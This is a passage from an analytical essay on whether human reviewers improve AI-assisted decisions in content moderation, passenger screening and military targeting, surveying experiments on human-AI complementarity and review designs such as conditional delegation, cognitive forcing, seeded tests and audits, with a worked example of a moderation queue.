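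*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. If only accuracy had mattered, the experimenters would usually have done better to use just the human or just the AI.

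The averages hide a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. The formula in the section on automation bias shows how good they have to be. As before, *q* is the share of the machine's advice that is right, and the reviewer follows a share *a* of right advice and *b* of wrong advice. She improves on the machine only if she corrects more errors than she introduces:

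(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) > *q*(1 − *a*)

Dividing both sides by (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) gives

(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) > *q*/(1 − *q*)

The left side is how many times more likely she is to reject wrong advice than right advice. If 90% of flags are right, it must exceed 9. If 99% are right, it must exceed 99, which would be hard for anyone to achieve. A better classifier therefore makes it harder for the reviewer to improve on its decisions, even if her skill doesn't change.

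The opposite is true when threats are rare. In the example of ten million travellers, only 0.9% of flags were right, so a reviewer passes the test even if she is no better than a coin flip at telling right flags from wrong ones. She would also pass by discarding every flag, because the formula gives a missed suspect no more weight than a needless check. An agency has to decide how much worse a missed suspect is than a needless check before it can say whether review helps.

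Most of the experiments asked people to choose from fixed options, and the losses occurred in these tasks. When people created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain, but it could have been due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how people usually review flags. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was small and also too uncertain to rely on.

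Recchia and colleagues point out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, but newer evidence doesn't support the idea that the losses are disappearing as AI improves. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human audits. Dividing the labour between people and AI was linked to better results, though experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

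People working with AI sometimes do better than either would alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. Ordering stock is very different from deciding whether a speech incites violence, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) identifies a condition that might carry over better. Its participants worked with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely participants were to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's.

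A language model's stated confidence may not help moderators find its mistakes. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. A simple adjustment made their stated confidence much more realistic but did not change how their answers ranked by confidence. Moderators need the mistakes to rank near the bottom, so the adjustment would not help them.

These results concern what happens after a flag reaches a reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis left out tasks that a person or a machine couldn't do alone. Finding the items to flag is such a task, and people need machines for it whether or not they then improve on the machine's decisions. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers couldn't reliably decide which tweets were hateful, but half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In their simulation, moderators reviewing the tweets with the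 highest scores and the most engagement could prevent 80% of exposure to English-language hate for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation assumed that moderators would successfully deal with every hateful tweet they saw, so it supports using machines to sort posts but doesn't show that people should make the final decision.

### What happened when the moderators went home

The COVID-19 pandemic created something close to a natural experiment by suddenly leaving platforms with far fewer moderators at work. According to its transparency figures, YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months. Appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, and about half succeeded, up from a quarter. YouTube therefore restored some 160,000 videos, four times as many as in the previous three months. The share of all removals that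 it later reversed rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

Wrongful removals clearly rose, but the figures are weaker evidence of how accurate the software was, because YouTube also changed what it used the software to do. The company said it had accepted lower accuracy to remove as much harmful material as possible, and its removals in sensitive areas such as violent extremism more than tripled. A lower cut-off for removal would have caught more lawful videos regardless of how many moderators were working.

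Facebook, by contrast, removed less material about suicide and self-harm because it had fewer people to review it. It also couldn't always offer appeals, so a fall in the number of posts it restored would not mean it had made fewer mistakes. Losing moderators could therefore lead a company to remove too much or too little, depending on how it set its software to handle posts nobody reviewed. The classifiers of 2020 were much weaker than today's language models, so the same experiment might turn out differently now.

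### An answerable person, even at a cost in accuracy

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which Vargas Penagos quotes, states that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights also wants AI to remain under human control. Neither position depends on people making fewer mistakes than AI.

Suppose relying on software alone led to eight wrongful detentions for every hundred people flagged, and having an officer decide with the software's help led to ten. Requiring the officer would mean accepting two more wrongful detentions per hundred. That can be defensible, because a detained person can put her side to the officer, a court can question him about his reasons, and his superiors can discipline him. But anyone who defends it should acknowledge the extra wrongful detentions and show that the officer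 really can answer for the decision, because an officer who only rubber-stamps the result adds the mistakes of a human process without the accountability.

Accountability doesn't necessarily require a person to review every case. UNESCO allows responsibility to rest with a legal entity, such as a company. Vargas Penagos reports Griffin and Stallman's view that platforms don't need human moderators just for accountability, since the EU's Digital Services Act already provides for liability and regulatory oversight. This argument is persuasive for removed posts, which a platform can restore, but much less so for air strikes or arrests, which a fine on the organisation can't undo.

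If the law requires a person to decide, the agency can't use the machine alone, so the right test is whether the machine improves the person's decisions, rather than complementarity. Both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses suggest that it usually does, though the 2024 analysis found signs of publication bias in favour of such results, so the true benefit may be smaller. This supports a narrower argument for complementing human judgement, which is that AI will often help a person who has to decide anyway, even if it would have been more accurate alone.

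### Replacing the moderator

Vargas Penagos describes a theoretical "point of no return", at which a machine performs so well that human involvement makes it less effective. He thinks automated moderation hasn't reached it. It may have for some categories of content, since people in the experiments made results worse on average when the AI was better than they were. If a platform finds that its software is more accurate than its moderators at spotting spam or known execution videos, it has little reason to have people check each result. Even if the two were equally accurate, the harm to moderators would make it hard to justify having them watch executions.

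The comparison has to hold for the particular language and type of content, not just on average. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that moderation without human review would leave more hate online and remove more legitimate speech. Their results support this for GPT-5.1 and older classifiers with short instructions, but not necessarily for a newer model given a platform's full rules.

Platforms can also reduce moderators' exposure without replacing them. Macdonald and colleagues recommend developing tools that blur parts of an image or let a moderator ask software questions about a video instead of watching it. These tools protect moderators but make their review somewhat less reliable, since a moderator who relies on the software's description of a clip can't easily tell when it is wrong.

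### Refusing the use altogether

EDRi argues that human review cannot make up for the flaws of automated passenger screening. If the "margin of error" that the CJEU accepted can exceed 80%, it says, governments can use software of almost any quality as long as they add a manual check. It also criticises the Court for not setting a minimum level of precision, and for ignoring confirmation bias and the pressure on police to intervene once a system has flagged someone.

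A fixed minimum would be too blunt, because the harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. But EDRi is right that "subject to human review" sets no limit on its own. If reviewers tend to confirm what the software suggests, the agency can't assume they will remove most of the errors.

EDRi also objects that screening everyone who flies makes everyone a suspect until databases and algorithms clear them. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system with excellent reviewers, so evidence about how well humans and AI complement each other does not answer it. The opposing argument is that screening is necessary. The Court accepted general collection for flights into and out of the EU because of the nature of the threat, but allowed it for flights within the EU only when a country faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

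### Making institutions justify the system first

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green makes a broader criticism than EDRi, aimed at human oversight policies in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He thinks the policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help, because they legitimise governments' use of flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the frontline staff who are supposed to catch the errors.

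Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. To defend a screening program, an agency would have to test officers on realistic hits, including wrong ones, and publish how many of the wrong ones they caught, rather than just promise that an officer will look at every hit.

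The passenger-data judgment supports Green's worry, since the Court relied on human review to uphold a system that was usually wrong. It also offers a counterargument, because the Court ruled out self-learning systems partly to keep that review effective, which even EDRi welcomes as a considerable restriction. A requirement for human review can therefore limit which algorithms a government may use, if a court takes it seriously.

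Evidence from before deployment also may not predict how reviewers will behave after a year of mostly false flags. An agency could run a trial without acting on the software's output, but staff who know their decisions have no effect may review differently. Approval would therefore have to be provisional, with further tests once the system was in use.

Institutional review can also become a formality, particularly if the agency that wants the system writes the justification. Green proposes public scrutiny as a safeguard, but this is harder to achieve in counterterrorism than in welfare or policing. An intelligence service will argue that publishing its error rates would help people evade detection. It could still give those rates to a court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance. The German and Belgian passenger units already publish how many hits their staff reject or forward,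 without revealing the criteria behind them.

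## Designs that make review more than a formality

Green proposes making agencies prove that their reviewers catch mistakes. To do that, agencies would need to know which working arrangements help reviewers catch them. Researchers have tested several, mostly on students and online volunteers.

### Letting the model decide only where people trust it

Conditional delegation lets a model act alone only on the kinds of cases that people have approved in advance. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this with 240 online workers, who wrote rules for a model that detects abusive comments (*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, 2022). Each worker searched for a word, read comments containing it, and decided whether to trust the model on such comments. Most saw the model's verdicts as they read, while a comparison group wrote plain keyword rules without the model. Even a common word like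 "you" could make a good rule, because the model was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word.

The rules made the model's flags more precise, both on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data and on less familiar Reddit comments. On Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, they also beat plain keyword rules, which report every comment containing a listed word. A platform dealing with a new armed group and its slang is probably closer to the Reddit case.

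The experiment measured how many reports were correct, but not how much abuse the rules missed. Lai and colleagues also mention a small field trial in which the model reported comments on a Reddit forum without such rules. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

A platform can also send human reviewers only the cases where the model is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of online workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' judgments for only those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

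The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict, rather than asking it how confident it was. This consistency predicted its mistakes fairly well. At the experiment's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, human raters would need about 61 hours for the 280 sentences, or two hours for each additional correct verdict.

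### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested different ways of presenting an AI's suggestions. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

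When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people shown its suggestion from the start followed it, compared with 48% of those in the forcing designs. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than the other two.

Forcing raised the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong from 8% to 27%, well below the 49% that people achieved without AI. Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so people probably rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. That trade-off may suit a police unit that considers a wrongful arrest much worse than a second look at a file. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

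Forcing is harder to apply to moderation, because moderators already know that the software flagged the posts in their queue. The platform can hide the score and suggested category and mix in some unflagged posts, but moderators then have to spend time on those too.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to make people rely more on AI whether it was right or wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only if it lets the person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't make this easy. For example, if software flags a video for praising a terrorist group, it can give the moderator the time at which the narrator does so and a transcript of his words. She can then check the flag in a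 few seconds instead of just deciding whether to believe it.

Jain and colleagues compared these two kinds of help on the sentences hardest for their AI. When the AI was right, workers who saw only search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the AI was wrong, this evidence did not measurably lower workers' accuracy. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when it was right, but worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when workers had evidence-only help with the 280 least certain sentences.

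In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A platform that tests its review screens only on new recruits could miss this.

Arguments for and against made no difference here, perhaps because workers ignored them. In the German reporting experiment, they helped people reject wrong advice, but there was no sign that better legal classification led to milder decisions. Sekwenz and colleagues found that when the AI suggested too broad a provision, 91.7% of people who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though the difference could be due to chance.

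Another option is to give people smaller questions and hide the AI's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who worked this way did not show the signs of over-reliance that appeared when others saw the AI's two most likely answers. But when the AI was right, they were 25 percentage points less accurate than those who saw its answers.

The most realistic of these tests is in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an assistant for court staff in Los Angeles who review debt claims that the defendant hasn't contested. The assistant assesses each legal requirement and highlights the passage or table that supports its answer. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with it. The case files were real, but the students had more time than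 the court's staff.

Court files suit this design because their 55 or so pages usually contain the evidence the reviewer needs. An airline booking may not. To clear Yusuf Rahman, the reviewer had to find out where the suspect's birth date came from, and only another police force knew.

### Testing the reviewers

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so their employers can't measure performance by waiting for one. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag during a normal shift. The employer knows where the fictional threats are and can calculate what share each screener finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the technique, and that employers also use it to identify screeners who miss too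 many threats.

Projection also makes threats appear more often, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) cites studies in which projection improved screeners' vigilance and detection. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) suggests that the software could target a screener's weaknesses, for example by showing more threats in cluttered bags. But some inserted images look unrealistic, and a screener who learns to spot the fakes may score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

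A platform can do the same with seeded posts, for which experts have already agreed on the correct decision. The seeds must include lawful posts as well as violations, since a moderator who removes everything would get a perfect score on violations alone. The platform also needs many seeds, because a moderator who gets 40 of 50 right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from 69% to 91%. Experts must keep producing new seeds as moderators learn to recognise the old ones, and every violent seed exposes a moderator to disturbing material just to test them.

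In a blind second review, another moderator judges the same post without knowing the first decision. Disagreement reveals cases that need a closer look. Combining independent opinions can also improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues' workers were 75.1% accurate individually and 80.6% accurate by majority vote. But a second review won't expose an error that both moderators make, which is a particular risk if they had the same poor training.

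### Caps, escalation and audits

A cap limits how many flags a reviewer handles in a shift. At two minutes a post and six hours of viewing a day, the cap would be 180 posts, compared with 1,440 at 15 seconds each. A cap doesn't add moderators, so some posts will wait, or managers will have to let the software decide more of them. But managers then make that choice openly, instead of leaving moderators to make it by skimming posts to meet a quota.

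Penalty-free escalation lets a moderator pass a doubtful post to a specialist without falling behind on her quota, which removes one reason to click "Remove" when she is unsure. But it takes specialists' time, and some moderators will escalate cases they could have decided themselves.

The case for both measures rests mainly on reasoning and moderators' accounts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of largely artificial tasks. Neither kind of work can show whether a cap still improves decisions after a year.

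Audits are easier to try in the field. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students independently review 188 debt judgments that the Los Angeles court had already granted. They found that the court should have refused 4% outright and awarded less money in 10%, while 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The court's staff had about four minutes per case, whereas each auditor took 14 on average. With three auditors per case, the audit took about 130 hours, roughly ten times as long as the original review. It concerned human review without AI, but unlike most of the experiments, it measured real decisions.

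The researchers examined only judgments the court had granted, so they couldn't find claims it had wrongly refused. Likewise, a platform that audits only confirmed flags will find wrongful removals but no missed threats. It should also sample the flags that moderators rejected and the posts that the software never flagged. If one in 1,000 unflagged posts breaks the rules, auditors must read about 3,000 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. They will find more by sampling posts that scored just below the cut-off, though a small random sample is still useful for finding material the classifier doesn't recognise.

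Corrections also have to reach the source of an error. In the Colombian cartoon case, the image stayed in the hash database despite 210 successful appeals. Some bad entries may be deliberate. Macdonald and colleagues describe an attack in which someone creates an image with the same perceptual hash as a company's logo and gets it into the database, so that the platform blocks the logo. Each entry therefore needs a record of who added it and why, and repeated successful appeals should suspend it automatically. If companies share the database, the correction must reach all of them.

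A watchlist reviewer who discovers that prosecutors have cleared a man needs a way to get the police force that entered the alert to cancel it. Otherwise the software will flag him again on his next flight.

### The change to Maven after Minab

After the Minab strike, the American military added a check on old intelligence to its targeting software, Maven. Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of upgrades, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The upgrades are meant to make the system do this before it recommends anything, according to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), which also cites Bloomberg. The military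 also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

This is the right kind of check for Minab, where the coordinates matched a database entry that was wrong. A recent photograph of a playground, for instance, would contradict an entry for a naval building. But Maven can't correct the military's official databases, so an outdated entry will remain until a person changes it. Officials reportedly ignored earlier alerts to re-verify old intelligence. A new warning will help only if somebody has to resolve it before the strike can go ahead.

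Neither account gives figures for how many outdated targets the new checks catch. The Pentagon could measure this by planting outdated targets in an exercise, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake guns.

### One queue of 1,000 flagged posts

Suppose software flags 1,000 posts in a day, of which 800 break the rules and 200 are lawful. Suppose also that moderators clear 60 of the lawful posts when they spend 15 seconds on each flagged post, and 120 when they spend two minutes.

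The platform now lets the model decide 400 posts in categories that people trust, of which only four are lawful. Moderators spend two minutes on each of the other 600 and rescue 60% of the 196 lawful ones, as before. They then start recording a judgement before seeing the score, which adds 30 seconds per post. If this reduces their agreement with wrong flags by a quarter, as in the meal experiment, they rescue 137 lawful posts, up from about 118. Highlighting evidence then saves as much time as it did for the law students, with no change in accuracy.

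Moderators also escalate 30 doubtful posts to specialists, who study each for ten minutes and keep 12 that would otherwise have been removed. A blind second review of 50 confirmed posts finds three more mistakes.

| | Lawful posts rescued | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 posts, 15 seconds each | 60 | 4.2 |
| All 1,000 posts, two minutes each | 120 | 33.3 |
| Model decides 400, people review 600 | 118 | 20 |
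| The same, with judgement before score | 137 | 25 |
| The same, with highlighted evidence | 137 | 18.5 |
| Escalation of 30 posts | 12 more | 5 more |
| Blind second review of 50 posts | 3 more | 2.1 more |
| 30 seeded posts | none | 1.3 more |

The seeds don't directly help any user, but they let the platform check whether its moderators catch 70% of wrong flags. One day's seeds would estimate the catch rate to within about 16 percentage points, and ten days' seeds to within about five.

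Suppose the four lawful posts in the trusted categories are copies of one news clip that someone wrongly added to the hash database. A random audit of 40 of the 400 trusted posts would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding any of them. But if one user appeals and staff spend half an hour tracing and deleting the entry, they prevent four wrongful removals every day the clip keeps circulating.

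Together, the measures rescue about 152 lawful posts in 27 hours, compared with 120 in 33 hours if moderators simply spend two minutes on every post. The measures would also take 33 hours without the time saved by highlighting evidence. The estimated benefits of judging first and highlighting evidence come from controlled studies of other tasks, and those of escalation and second review are invented. The table also leaves out violations that moderators wrongly clear, which judging first might well increase.

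The staffing estimate is less speculative. Even the quicker version takes more than six times as long as the 15-second review. At 2.5 minutes a post and six hours of viewing a day, each moderator could handle 144 posts, so the 600 posts alone would need five moderators. With only three, 168 posts would remain unreviewed at the end of the day.
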